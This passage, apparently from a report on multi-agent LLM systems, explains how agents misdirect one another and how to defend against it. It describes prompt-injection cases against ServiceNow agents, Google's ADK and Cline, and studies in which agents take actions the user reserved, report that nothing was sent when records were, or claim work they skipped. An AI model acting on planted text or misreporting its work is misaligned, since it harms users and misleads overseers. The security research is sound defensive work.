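Bappy and colleagues built a pipeline of ten agents, including a reviewer, a critic and a validator whose job was to catch mistakes. They ran 1,080 attacks on it, using GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2.5. Without an attack, the pipeline got 80% of its tasks right. Each of the four types of attack succeeded more than 60% of the time. After a successful attack, the pipeline recovered in at most 22% of cases, so the three checking agents added little protection. However, an attack could count as successful without making the final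 answer wrong. Planted content, for example, only had to cross two handoffs without an agent flagging it.

Missing checks make an attack possible, but the model affects how often it works. Bappy and colleagues conclude that vulnerability is a property of the architecture and that changing the model doesn't change it. Their formula for the success rate has no term for the model, but only because it counts an attack as successful whenever a message breaks one of the boundary rules. Whether a message breaks them can depend on how the model behaves. In their own results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently resisted attacks best and GPT-5-mini worst. The difference between models was much larger in *INFUSE* (2026), a test of prompt injection in which attackers compromised Claude-Haiku-4.5 in 8% of runs and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite-Preview in 42%.

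### The confused deputy

The purchasing agent is allowed to spend the company's money, and the supplier is not. If the supplier's text reaches the purchasing agent and triggers a payment, the supplier has used the agent's authority. Computer scientists call this the confused deputy problem, after Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988).

The incident in Hardy's example happened about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers. Users could run a compiler, which translates code into a form the computer can execute, and could name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept statistics. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no permission to overwrite that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system allowed the write and the billing information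 was lost.

The compiler had two sources of authority, its own permission and the user's, and no way to specify which one it was using. Hardy rejected the fix of checking for the billing file's name, because the directory held other sensitive files and some users might have a legitimate reason to write there. His solution was a capability, a token that identifies a file and grants permission to use it. A user who wants output in a certain file has to give the compiler a capability for that file, which is possible only if the user already has one.

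In the chair purchase, the equivalent would be permission to make one payment of at most €3,000 to one of a few approved suppliers, instead of general access to the company's account. Planted text could still influence which of those suppliers gets the order, but the money could not go anywhere else.

When AppOmni tested ServiceNow's Now Assist agents in 2025, a user with few rights planted text in a support ticket (The Hacker News, 2025). When an administrator asked an agent to process the ticket, that agent recruited a more powerful one, which copied a confidential ticket into the user's own ticket, where the user could read it. This worked because the agents ran with the rights of the administrator who started the task, not those of the user who wrote the text. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. The company told AppOmni that the behaviour was intended,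 and clarified its documentation.

The other demonstration involved the public repository for Google's Agent Development Kit, a set of tools for building agents. One agent there sorted code changes proposed by anyone on the internet, while a more powerful agent obeyed only comments from trusted accounts. Lisichkin (2026), in *I'll Just Call You*, describes the weakness that the security company Pillar found. The first agent posted from a trusted account, so a stranger's text could lead it to write a comment that triggered the more powerful agent.

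The sender check worked as designed, because the comment did come from a trusted account. But it let in a stranger's words under a trusted name, which is the opposite of the mistake the road stations made when they sent back Mar-Issar's letters.

In a replica of the project, Lisichkin showed that an attacker could edit other people's comments and make it look as if a reviewer had approved malicious code. Google paid no reward because a person would still have had to accept the code. It did fix the problem and, according to OECD's *AI Agent-to-Agent Attack Exposes Security Flaws in Google's ADK for Python* (2026), deleted the vulnerable workflows. Pillar calls this the first practical case of one agent exploiting another in a production system. The flaw was in a live system, but the attack was only a demonstration.

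### Real attacks

In late February 2026, an account called hackerbot-claw, which described itself as an AI agent, attacked several open-source software projects. Sharma (2026), of the security company StepSecurity, reports that the account ran its own code in at least four of seven targets and tried to manipulate an AI code reviewer into adding malicious code.

One target was the software company Datadog, which describes the attack in *When an AI agent came knocking* (Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper). The attacker twice submitted planted instructions to a Claude-based agent that sorts incoming bug reports, but the agent recognised both attempts and carried on with its normal work. The attacker had more success against an automated workflow without AI, but the workflow's limited permissions allowed only a harmless change outside the main version of the code.

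An attack on Cline, an AI coding assistant, went further. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*, an attacker reportedly combined prompt injection against the AI agent that sorted Cline's bug reports with a conventional weakness to obtain credentials for publishing software. On 17 February 2026, the attacker published an unauthorised version of Cline that also installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent with wide access to the user's computer. People downloaded it about 4,000 times in eight hours, according to a blog post quoted in LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026). Cline maintains that the release contained no malicious code, and it found no evidence that user data was exposed.

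The Cline attack affected real users, but it depended on content that misled a single agent. In the two cases where one agent's output misdirected another, researchers demonstrated the flaw without harming anyone. So there is still little published evidence of real harm from agents misdirecting each other, although victims might not notice or report such attacks.

### What newer models and defences have changed

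Newer models resist familiar attacks much better. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) reports that, by autumn 2026, fewer than 1% of the attacks people had written for an earlier public competition worked on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. But when a team of AI agents searched for new attacks in the same study, it found ones that still worked. The tests included four versions of Gemini with Google's protections outside the model switched off, so the results don't show how often an attack on the finished product would work.

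Progress has not been steady either. *INFUSE* judged 19.6% of attacked runs compromised on average. The rate was 26% for GPT-5, 13% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for the much smaller GPT-5-Nano. A model that resists an attack may still fail at the user's task. Claude-Haiku-4.5 had one of the lowest rates of compromise, but its success rate still fell from 75% to 53% under attack. That would be enough for an attacker who only wants to stop the purchase.

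Attackers can also try more than once. Hamsen and colleagues quote Anthropic's estimate that an attacker with 100 attempts had a 21.7% chance of getting at least one past Claude Opus 4.6, down from 40.7% for the older Sonnet 4.5. A supplier whose page many agents visit gets many attempts with no extra effort.

Some designers now assume that an attack will eventually succeed. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) counts a system as secure only if an agent can't exceed the authority it was given, even when an attacker controls everything it says. A standard set-up failed against all four threats the paper considered, including the confused deputy. Three of four widely used frameworks had no built-in way to confine an agent. *Bounded Agents* (2026) proposes treating messages from subagents as information and never as permission, which comes only from signed records that the agents can't alter. Nothing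 the quotes agent said about the budget could then change how much the purchasing agent was allowed to spend.

### Telling tampering from honest loss

The purchasing agent overspends by €120 whether an agent left "including delivery" out of a hurried summary by mistake or because of a supplier's hidden text. Bappy and colleagues found the same ambiguity between mistakes and attacks in 147 records of agents working with no known attacker. In those records, 452 of the 836 errors that people had marked fitted one of the four types of attack. In one record, an agent planned four searches, carried out none of them and answered from what it claimed to know already. A forged report that the searches were complete could have had the same result.

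The kind of error gives some indication of whether it was deliberate. Honest agents tend to lose conditions that don't matter for their immediate task, whoever benefits. A bank account number is very unlikely to change into somebody else's valid number by accident. But an attacker who knows how agents usually fail can imitate those failures, and dropping the delivery condition would easily pass for one.

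Records of the messages are more reliable. If the purchasing agent received something different from what the quotes agent sent, the change happened between them. If the two texts match, the quotes agent wrote the error, and the investigator has to look at what that agent had read. The investigator can also rerun the task several times with and without the suspect supplier's email. An error that appears only with the email probably came from it, whereas an orchestrator that habitually shortens "including delivery" will make the mistake either way.

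Tampering and accidental loss need different remedies. Exact copying, clearer prompts and more capable models all reduce accidental loss, but they can also carry planted text further along the chain. Defending against tampering requires limits on what each agent may do, checks on where a message came from, and new credentials if the attacker has stolen any.

Correcting the order may be enough after an honest mistake, but after an attack the planted text may still be there. In *Bad Memory* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 found a planted rule in its instruction files that told it to recommend a particular credit card. It refused to follow the rule and warned the user but left it to the user to delete, so the rule was still in the file for later sessions.

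## Does it help to show later agents the original request?

Re-grounding means showing a later agent the original request alongside the message it received, just as a secretary who rewrites a letter can enclose the original for comparison. The purchasing agent would get the order for twelve chairs at €245 along with the office manager's original sentence, in which the limit includes delivery. It would then have any details the earlier agents dropped, but it would still have to notice the differences between the two and act on them.

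### Mathematics problems with and without the original

The most thorough measurement of re-grounding is *The Decomposition Tax* (Bu, Peng and colleagues, 2026), which tested 21 open-weight models on 200 problems from each of two mathematics benchmarks, GSM-Hard and MATH-500. In the main experiment, a model solved each problem in four stages. Each stage was a separate call to the same model with its own fixed prompt, much like one agent in a chain. The first stage listed the problem's quantities and the question to be answered, and the later stages turned that list into arithmetic and an answer.

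Bu and colleagues ran every chain in two versions. In one, each stage after the first received only the previous stage's output. In the other, it also received the original problem, under the heading "Original problem (for reference)". The model, the stages and their prompts stayed the same. They call the difference in accuracy between the two versions the decomposition tax.

The largest difference in the main set of tests came from Google's Gemma-3-12B on MATH-500. The chain solved 15.0% of the problems without the original request and 55.5% with it, while a single call to the same model solved 79.5%. Re-grounding therefore recovered 63% of what the chain had lost compared with a single call. The median recovery was also 63% across the 322 comparisons where a single call led by more than five points.

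The loss of 40.5 points was well above average. Chains lost an average of 15 points when a stage had to condense the problem to its quantities and question, and only 4 when it had to restate the problem. But of the 20 models that ran the four-stage chain, 17 clearly lost accuracy on MATH-500, and 16 did on GSM-Hard. Newer models also lost accuracy. Gemma-4-12B solved 86.5% of MATH-500 in a single call, 45.0% in a chain without the original problem, and 82.0% in a chain with it.

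Stages that saw the original also had more text to read, and the extra length alone might have helped. To test this, Bu and colleagues made a placebo for GSM-Hard by replacing all, or all but one, of the problem's words with underscores. The placebo added at least 60% as many tokens as the real problem did, but accuracy fell by half a point to one point on the three models tested, so the benefit evidently came from the content. They didn't run a placebo on MATH-500, or test whether using the extra tokens for more reasoning would also have helped.

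Surprisingly, showing later agents half of the problem recovered almost none of the loss, and showing them three quarters recovered only 15 to 40%. This may be specific to mathematics, where one missing number can make a problem unsolvable. Part of another kind of request may be more useful, since an agent can understand a delivery date without seeing the budget.

### What to keep and where to show the original

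A problem might state that Anna has three times as many apples as Ben and that they have 12 between them. A list of its quantities would contain 3 and 12 but not how they are connected. When Bu and colleagues told the stage that made the list to include "every relationship stated between them", the loss fell on all nine models they tested on MATH-500 and three of four on GSM-Hard. These are the points that Gemma-3-12B lost on MATH-500 in a three-stage chain, depending on that one instruction:

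| What the stage had to pass on | As prose | As a list |
|---|---|---|
| Quantities and the question | 11.5 | 36.5 |
| Quantities, relationships and the question | 4.5 | 7.0 |

"Twelve chairs, €3,000, 14 March" likewise contains every number in the office manager's request, but the orchestrator dropped "including delivery", which defines how the limit relates to the price.

The 36.5 points are partly due to a poorly chosen prompt. When Bu and colleagues removed mathematical vocabulary, such as "numerical quantities", from the three-stage chain, the loss shrank by 11.5 to 35 points on all seven models that had shown one. The same change made little difference to most models in a four-stage chain. So the instruction to keep relationships seems useful, but its effect could be much smaller in another system.

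The researchers tested which single stage should see the original request, using a chain whose first stage restated the problem fairly fully and whose second stage condensed it. Showing the original to the third stage, after the loss, worked better than showing it to the second on all seven models and both benchmarks, even though later stages build on the second stage's work. With Gemma-3-12B on MATH-500, showing it only to the third stage recovered 23.5 points, compared with 25 when every stage saw it. Showing it only to the second stage lowered the score by 2.5 points, and on that benchmark it lowered scores at least slightly for all seven models. Presumably the second stage already had most of what it needed and condensed whatever it read.

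The third stage was also the one that solved the problem, which could explain part of its advantage. But in another chain, where the loss came before the second stage, giving that stage the original helped all seven models on MATH-500. In the chair purchase, the orchestrator condenses the request, so a second copy would not help it. The copy would help the quotes agent, which has to ask for delivered prices, and the purchasing agent, which pays.

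Bu and colleagues also tested a stronger rule for predicting which stages need the original. Under this rule, a condensed message would hurt a stage that could only convert it into an expression, but not one that was free to reason through the problem again. Before running two new chains, they committed to seven predictions and a criterion for rejecting the rule. Four of the predictions distinguished it from a simpler rule that considered only the message. Three of these four failed, and the fourth produced no valid result. In one new chain, Gemma-3-12B gained 46 points when the stage that was free to reason saw the original, but only 9 when the restricted stage did. Designers therefore can't tell from the prompts which stage needs the original, and have to test the stages one at a time.

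It is uncertain how far these figures apply to instructions. On LastLetter, a task without mathematics, the loss was smaller in all four comparisons, though these covered only two models. An agent also has good reason to use the original when solving a math problem, because it needs the numbers, but it can buy chairs without looking at the delivery condition.

### Actions the user had reserved

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied a problem closer to the chair purchase in *MasDrift*, which tests whether agents respect limits on what they may do. They wrote 600 tasks from fields such as finance, healthcare and law. In each, the user asked the agents to do some preparation but hold off on the final steps. For example, the agents might have to draft a referral letter but not fax it yet. The agents had the tools to do both, and there was no attacker.

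A single agent with the whole request took a reserved action in 0.4% of tasks, averaged over five models. The rate was 0.7% for agents working together as equals and 11.7% for hierarchies, in which supervisors passed the work down. With three levels of supervisors, it was 19.8%. Hierarchies also completed the required work in 97% of tasks, compared with 86% for agents working as equals, so designers have a good reason to use them.

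In one run, a school had asked a clinic for a child's immunisation record, and the user wanted a nurse to review the record before anything went to the school. The top agent passed this condition on, but a supervisor below it forwarded empty messages to two workers. Both workers sent the record, yet the user received a final report that nothing had gone out.

Every supervisor's prompt had required it to include a heading for the limits of the user's authorisation. Lecture slides from UT Austin recommend a similar form, with fields for the objective, output, tools and boundaries. Such a form can't preserve a condition if a supervisor forwards an empty message.

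Xu and colleagues compared two defences. In the first, a separate agent read the user's request and the list of tools, then wrote a rule for each tool. Each rule specified what the tool could be used for and whether that use was allowed now, only after the user's approval, or never. A monitor checked every call against these rules, regardless of what the handoffs contained. In the second defence, each agent passed the rules on with the task and could tighten them for the next agent but not relax them.

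| Model | Reserved actions, no defence | Reserved actions, checked against the request | Change in tasks completed, checked against the request | Change in tasks completed, rules passed down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 9.5% | 5.1% | +0.7 points | −6.5 points |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 8.6% | 3.1% | −1.9 | −29.3 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 5.2% | 2.0% | +1.1 | −5.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.2% | 5.2% | −4.1 | −11.4 |
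| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.6% | 0.4% | −1.2 | −8.0 |
| Sol leading Nano workers | 12.5% | 2.0% | −4.5 | −36.3 |

Passing the rules down the chain stopped almost every reserved action, but it also stopped much of the work the user wanted. The agents could not anticipate what later agents would need and tightened the rules far too much. In the worst case, the monitor blocked more than half of the calls the task required.

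Checking against the original request worked better than the table suggests. The test automatically granted the user's approval whenever the monitor requested it, which accounts for most of the remaining reserved actions. When Xu and colleagues rescored the runs as if the user had refused every time, reserved actions fell to 0.1% of tasks or less. The refusals lowered completion by at most about one further point, except with GPT-5.6 Sol, where it fell by almost six.

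These results support checking actions against the original request more than they support showing agents the request. With Qwen3.7 Plus in the three-level hierarchy, agents took reserved actions in 33.5% of tasks, but a model that judged the messages found the restriction weakened or missing in only 1.3%. Most of these agents had apparently received the restriction and violated it anyway, so seeing it again in the original request might not have stopped them.

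GPT-5.6 Sol had the opposite problem. Its agents weakened or lost the restriction in 45% of runs, mostly when the first agent restated the task, but they rarely took a reserved action. When Sol led a hierarchy of workers running on the cheaper GPT-5.4 Nano, the workers took a reserved action in 24.9% of tasks, compared with 1.0% when they also ran on Sol. Re-grounding would probably have helped the Nano workers, because many of them had never seen the restriction.

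### Constraints kept outside the conversation

The rules in *MasDrift* worked best when they stayed outside the chain, where no agent could reword them. *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) proposes doing this for every constraint that matters for safety. The system would store each one as explicit state, with a version number, a scope, an expiry date and a condition that software can check. Before a critical action, such as deleting a file or sending data outside the company, software would consult the current state instead of relying on an agent's memory of the rule.

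In their example, a user wants a login bug fixed without losing any tests. An agent that has lost the condition about tests might delete a failing test and report that all tests pass. Under the proposal, software would block the deletion even if no one had reminded the agent.

Explicit state can also be updated when the user's wishes change. If the office manager raises the limit to €3,500 halfway through, the enclosed original request is out of date, and an agent that relies on it will reject an offer that only the new limit allows.

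Li and colleagues tried a simple version on 4,979 recorded runs from *AgentLeak*. Filtering only the final outputs again left private data in internal messages and shared memory, in 68.8% of runs. Checking every message and memory entry against a disclosure policy reduced that to 4.6%. Replaying old records can't show how agents would have coped without the removed data. The policy was also already available, whereas a real system would have to derive it from what the user wrote.

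Vague wishes are hard to turn into checks. Li and colleagues give the example "be careful with this data", and propose leaving such cases to written policy or a person. The office manager's price limit, "no more than €3,000, including delivery", is easy to turn into a check, but the condition "for the new meeting room" is not.

Another option is to put a lost constraint back into the message. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, tested this on office tasks with an unmet condition, such as a document that needed a security review before anyone could send it. They took 64 handoffs, most of which no longer treated the condition as a reason to stop. Agents working from these handoffs chose a forbidden action in 85.2% of runs. When the researchers added an instruction to stop and explained what was missing, who could approve it and what to do in the meantime, the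 agents chose no forbidden actions.

The order to stop made most of the difference. In a related test with new handoffs, the order alone reduced the rate of forbidden actions from 81.2% to zero. Adding only a statement of what was missing left the rate at 73.4%, presumably because an agent can read that approval is missing and treat it as a formality.

The experiment probably exaggerates both the problem and the benefit of the repair. The agents had instructions to treat the handoff as authoritative and not to stop because of its caveats, and the repair could also change the action that the handoff recommended. Still, the results suggest that showing agents the original request can restore a restriction only as firmly as the user worded it, and users don't always explicitly tell agents to stop.

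### Results in shared files

Agents also retell their results on the way back up the chain. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes subagents that write their results to shared files so that the lead agent does not have to retell them. The lead agent also saves its plan to memory, because it would otherwise lose the plan once its context grew past 200,000 tokens.

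*MechMath Agent Team* (2026) describes a system for mathematical research that goes further. The system's orchestrator passes a file from one subagent to the next without reading it, much as a relay rider carries a sealed tablet. This prevents the orchestrator from garbling a proof, but also from noticing that a page is missing.

Other systems, such as the one in *Design and Cross-Domain Evaluation of an Agent Execution Harness* (2026), give agents summaries of earlier results with references to the full versions. In that system, the agent that reviews the finished work also gets the user's original objective, so its check doesn't depend on how earlier agents described the task.

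*AppSci-Bench* (2026) offers some evidence that details are lost when one agent retells a request to another. In it, an orchestrator had to give a coding subagent the exact names of the data fields a program would use. In 29 of 54 failures involving these names, the orchestrator had a name but never passed it on. All 29 concerned documents attached to a request, so they reflect one recurring mistake more than a general failure rate. An agent that read the task file and wrote the code itself would have avoided the handoff.

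A shared file preserves only what somebody has written in it. In a later system for building software, Anthropic had one agent expand a request of one to four sentences into a full specification. A second agent built the program in steps and a third tested it. These two communicated through files and agreed in advance what would count as finished, with 27 criteria for one step alone. Anthropic kept technical details out of the specification because mistakes in it would have spread to everything built from it. The files stopped later agents from rewording the specification, but the first agent had already reworded the user's request when it wrote the specification.

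### The costs of enclosing the original

Re-grounding makes inputs longer, though often not by much. In the experiments by Bu and colleagues, a chain with the original typically used 17% more tokens than one without it, and at most 2.7 times as many. The office manager's request would add only a few lines. The added length becomes a serious problem when the "original" includes long attachments or everything that other agents have written. *The Orchestrator's Tax*, an article on software developer Martin Fowler's website, describes how a casual request to check on some subagents brought one agent's entire transcript, with tens of thousands of tokens of reasoning and tool output, into the main conversation.

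Privacy is a harder problem, because including the original request shows later agents details they don't need. One compromise, suggested by the first defence in *MasDrift*, is to have a separate agent read the whole request and write the rules, while the others see only their own parts of the task. This exposes private details to one extra agent rather than to a new one at every step.

The experiments also relied on the enclosed request being genuine. A compromised orchestrator could change the limit before enclosing the request, and a supplier's web page could include a paragraph headed "Original request (for reference)". An agent that had learned to trust the original over its other messages would then be easier to deceive than one that had never seen an original. To rely on the enclosed text, the agent needs proof of who wrote it, such as a digital signature.

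## What does verifying each segment prove, and what does it miss?

Per-segment verification checks the sender and the message separately at each handoff. End-to-end verification checks the final message or action against what the original sender issued. A chain of agents can pass every per-segment check and still fail the end-to-end check.

### Four checks at one handoff

When the quotes agent sends an order to the purchasing agent, the purchasing agent can check the connection, the author, the text and the author's authority.

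TLS, the protocol behind secure websites, encrypts a connection and makes the server present a certificate that ties its name to a cryptographic key. Under mutual TLS, the client must present one too. According to the documentation for Certified, a software tool for setting this up, the server checks the client's certificate before it receives any request, which confirms that the client holds a particular key. The protection lasts only as long as the connection. Lun, Kolte and colleagues point out in *MIRROR* (2026) that some agents communicate through an outside gateway or message broker. Each agent then has a secure connection to the broker, but the broker can read and change everything that passes through it.

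A digital signature stays with the text instead. The quotes agent's software computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the message, and signs it with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed this message, however many brokers have handled it since. But a valid signature can also come from a thief who stole the key, or from the real quotes agent after a supplier's hidden text has misled it.

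The signature also reveals changes. If someone alters one digit of a bank account number, the hash no longer matches. Harmless differences such as extra spaces would change the hash too, so both sides first have to convert the message to the same standard form. The check detects only changes made after signing, and when an agent writes and signs a new text, the new signature covers only changes to that text.

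To confirm that the quotes agent was allowed to request an order, the purchasing agent needs a chain of signed delegations that it can follow back to the office manager. The manager signs a statement that the orchestrator may buy office furniture, the orchestrator signs one for the next agent, and so on.

### Four valid handoffs without the limit

Suppose the office adds a fifth agent that only makes payments, so the task goes through four handoffs after the orchestrator has read the request. Every agent has its own certificate, signing key and delegation. These are the parts of their messages that concern the purchase price:

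| Handoff | Signed message | What is left of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator to research agent | "Find suppliers for twelve chairs. Spend no more than €3,000, including delivery." | All of it |
| Research agent to quotes agent | "Get quotes for twelve chairs from these three suppliers. The budget is about €3,000." | A rough figure |
| Quotes agent to purchasing agent | "Order twelve chairs at €245 from the second supplier, plus delivery." | Nothing |
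| Purchasing agent to payment agent | "Pay the second supplier €3,120." | Nothing |

At the third handoff, the certificate belongs to the quotes agent, the signature is valid, the text has not changed since the agent signed it, and the agent had permission to request the order. The purchasing agent has no reason to reject the message. The fourth handoff also passes verification, and the office pays €120 too much.

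Each check compared a message with what its immediate sender had signed. None compared the third message with the first.

If the office keeps the signed messages, it can still use them afterwards to show that the research agent weakened the limit, the quotes agent dropped it, and no broker changed the text.

### The end-to-end argument

*End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (1984), by Jerome Saltzer, David Reed and David Clark, explains this kind of failure using the example of a program that copies a file from one computer's disk to another's. The network might damage the file, but so might either disk, the copying software or a computer's memory. Even a network that delivered every packet perfectly could not detect errors that happened outside it.

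Saltzer, Reed and Clark proposed that the program check the whole transfer. It stores a checksum, a number computed from the file's contents, along with the original. The receiving computer writes the file to its disk, reads it back, computes the checksum again and returns the result for comparison. If the numbers differ, the program repeats the transfer. The network then doesn't have to be perfect, but checks inside it can still save time, because resending one damaged packet is faster than resending a long file. They concluded that some functions can be complete and correct only with the help of the application at the endpoints.

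"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" describes a failure at MIT, where gateways connected several local networks. Each gateway verified a checksum on the data that arrived, so programmers assumed that transfers were reliable. But the checksums protected data only between gateways, and one gateway had a fault that occasionally swapped two bytes while copying data from its input to its output. The fault damaged source files of an operating system, and their owners had to compare them by hand with old printouts.

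A rewriting agent is in the same position as that gateway, except that it changes the data on purpose, as part of its job.

The same remedy works for agents that copy. The office manager signs the request, software forwards the text and signature together, and the payment agent checks the signature itself. It doesn't have to trust the agents in between not to change the words, and the check works equally well after any number of handoffs. An agent can still withhold the request, but the payment agent can refuse to pay without a signed request.

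Comparing texts does not work when agents rewrite the instruction. "Pay the second supplier €2,950" does not match the office manager's sentence, yet it may be what the manager wanted. Unlike a file transfer, which succeeds when the two files are identical, a purchase succeeds when it meets the buyer's conditions. The check at the far end therefore has to compare the payment with the original request and count delivery towards the limit. That requires knowledge that Saltzer, Reed and Clark expected only the application to have.

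### Email's experiment with vouching

Email has a similar problem. Under a standard called DKIM, the sender's mail system signs each message. Mailing lists and other forwarders often add a footer or a subject-line tag, which breaks the signature, so a legitimate message can look forged.

The Authenticated Received Chain, or ARC, was an attempt to fix this. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, published it as an experiment, RFC 8617, in 2019. Each participating forwarder recorded whether the message had passed the usual checks on arrival, then signed that record. A receiver that found a broken DKIM signature could see that the mailing list had recorded the signature as valid on arrival.

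This helped only if the receiver trusted the mailing list. A dishonest forwarder could write its own message and sign a statement that the message had arrived with a valid signature. ARC also did not record what a forwarder had changed, so a receiver could verify the whole chain and still not know whether the list had added a footer or replaced the text.

*Reclassifying ARC as Historic* (Adams and Levine, 2026) concludes that the ARC experiment is over. Its section "Signatures Are Not Trust" explains that receivers would have needed a reputation system covering potentially thousands of forwarders, and that attempts to build one failed over ten years. Receivers used lists of approved forwarders instead, which worked between organisations that knew each other but not across the open internet. ARC was more useful inside a single organisation, where the operator already controlled all the servers.

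An IETF working-group draft from April 2026 proposes reclassifying ARC as "Historic" and advises against new deployments. It is not a final decision, and it was due to expire on 24 October unless the group renewed it.

The planned successor is DKIM2. Its November 2026 draft, *DomainKeys Identified Mail Signatures v2 (DKIM2)* by Clayton, Chuang and Gondwana, requires a forwarder that changes a message to attach a "recipe" for undoing the change. For example, if a mailing list adds a two-line footer to a twelve-line message, the recipe is to copy lines 1 to 12. The receiver follows the recipe, computes the hash of the restored text and compares it with the hash the sender signed. The receiver can then check what the original said without trusting the forwarder, but still has to judge whether the added footer is harmless.

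A forwarder may also declare that it can't restore the earlier body. The receiver then has to decide whether to trust the forwarder, perhaps because it works for the receiver under contract. An agent that rewrites its message and discards the original leaves the next agent with the same decision. It could attach a recipe for restoring the original, but after a complete rewrite that recipe would have to contain the whole original text. Sending it would amount to re-grounding with proof of who wrote the original.

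A company that runs all its own agents resembles the single organisation where ARC was useful, so it can reasonably trust its agents' signed accounts of who handled a message. But the agents may still paraphrase the message inaccurately, even though the company controls them.

### What A2A signs

A2A (Agent2Agent) is an open standard for communication between agents that different companies may have built. Version 1.0 appeared in March 2026. Each agent publishes an Agent Card describing what it can do, where to contact it and how to log in. Agents then exchange messages as part of a task.

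In A2A, an agent's operator can convert the agent's card to a standard form and sign it, and the client fetches the operator's public key to check the signature. This matters because an attacker who can substitute a card can redirect all the client's messages. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, describes an attack called shadowing, in which a false card copies a trusted one and changes only the address. Signing and checking are both optional, and *Card Signing*, from the documentation for the agent framework AG2, describes them as separate settings. An operator can therefore sign every card without any client checking the signatures.

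The messages themselves have no standard signature. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), from a project that builds identity tools for agents, lists a message's fields as identifiers, the sender's role, the content and optional extra data. Under A2A's own security guidance, messages don't carry the identity of the user or client either, and identity is handled by the connection. Connections must be encrypted in production, and a card can specify mutual TLS. If a broker sits between two agents, the purchasing agent can verify the quotes agent's card but has no standard way to verify that agent's order.

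Developers can use the optional fields to add what is missing. Bernstein's *Signed A2A message receipts* describes a third-party project that signs a record of every message because a reviewer could not otherwise prove what one agent had sent another.

A2A also leaves most questions of authority to developers. An agent can pause a task to ask for authorisation, and agents can pass the request up the chain to a person. According to AGNTCY, the standard does not define what the authorisation permits, how long it lasts or how to revoke it. It provides no credential tied to a single task. Messages also have no field that names the requested operation, so the receiving agent has to infer it from the text. Software that should let the quotes agent ask for prices but not place orders therefore has no reliable label to check.

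### A verified agent with a false claim

A signature on an Agent Card shows who made the claims on the card, but not whether they are true. This becomes a problem when an orchestrator chooses between unfamiliar agents based on how good they claim to be.

Prakash (2026), in *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing*, simulated ten agents with known quality between 0.45 and 0.95. Three of them exaggerated their quality by 0.35 to 0.45, which put their claims above everyone else's. An orchestrator that always picked the highest claim got an average quality of 0.55, compared with 0.68 for picking at random. Picking by "attested" quality gave 0.95, but the simulation used each agent's true quality as its attested quality, so the result assumes a perfect attestation service.

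Prakash varied the number of agents, the share that lied and the size of their lies. Relying on self-reported scores was worse than random in only 10 of the 36 combinations, and most of those had many liars who exaggerated a lot.

A small test with real models is much weaker evidence. Prakash used Claude Sonnet, Claude Haiku and a version of Haiku that was limited to one or two sentences per answer but had the highest claimed quality. Over ten tasks, choosing by claimed quality gave an average score of 8.90 out of 10. Choosing at random and always choosing Sonnet, the attested best model, both gave 9.30, so attestation did no better than chance. Sonnet also judged the answers, including its own.

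Prakash proposes labeling every quality claim with its source: the agent itself, records of its past work, a trusted third party or an outside benchmark. Nobody has yet built the attestation service this would need. A company could start with its own records, such as how often an agent's messages kept the user's conditions.

### One message by several routes

Lun and colleagues designed MIRROR for agents that communicate through brokers but have no signing keys. The sender transmits a finished message over several routes, such as different brokers or gateways. With five routes, three carry the full message and its hash, and two carry only the hash. The receiver accepts a message if at least three of the five routes report the same hash, and takes the text from any route where the text matches that hash.

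The hash uses no secret key, so an attacker who changes the message can compute a new hash that matches it. All the protection comes from the majority. An attacker who controls two routes can make them agree with each other, but the three uncompromised routes are still the majority.

To test MIRROR, Lun and colleagues rebuilt He and colleagues' Agent-in-the-Middle attack from its published description. Every attack failed when the attacker controlled one or two of the five routes, and every attack succeeded when the attacker controlled three or more. Lun and colleagues acknowledge that this follows from the design, so the test mainly shows that their software works as intended.

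They also compared MIRROR with a language model that judged whether each message looked suspicious. In a test on the MetaGPT framework, the judge used 35 times as many tokens as an unprotected system, while MIRROR used no extra tokens because no model has to read the message again. The judge also blocked 41 to 44% of harmless outputs on programming tasks in the CAMEL framework, though it blocked none in AutoGen.

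MIRROR's overhead is less certain. It sends three copies of every message plus two hashes of 32 bytes each, and the receiver may have to wait for slow routes. Lun and colleagues did not measure this delay. They also did not measure how often MIRROR would block a genuine message, because all the routes in their tests ran on one shared system and could not fail separately. In real use, a route that breaks down counts against the majority just as a hostile one does. If an attacker controls one route and two others time out, the receiver rejects a genuine message.

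The shared system also left untested the main assumption, that routes fail independently. If each route independently has a 1% chance of being compromised, an attacker controls at least three of five about one time in 100,000. If all five run through one provider that has a 1% chance of being compromised, the attacker controls them all one time in 100. Lun and colleagues therefore recommend that no single provider carry a majority of the routes. Five routes split two, two and one between three providers can survive the loss of any one provider. But two providers may rent the same servers without their customers knowing.

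Lun and colleagues consider signatures the better choice where agents already have keys, since a signature reveals tampering on a single route. Neither signatures nor MIRROR's voting helps if the sender has already lost the limit. MIRROR's five routes all carry the same sender's version, unlike Sennacherib's two reports from Kumme, which came from different observers. If that version says "about €3,000", all five copies will match and the receiver will see no sign of the error.

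### A signed record of delegation

*HDP* (Dalugoda, 2026) proposes the Human Delegation Provenance protocol, which would record authority along the whole chain in a digital token that travels with the task. The token identifies the person who authorised the work, describes what they want, and includes an expiry time and optional limits on tools and the number of handoffs. The issuer, the system that creates the token for that person, signs all of this at the start.

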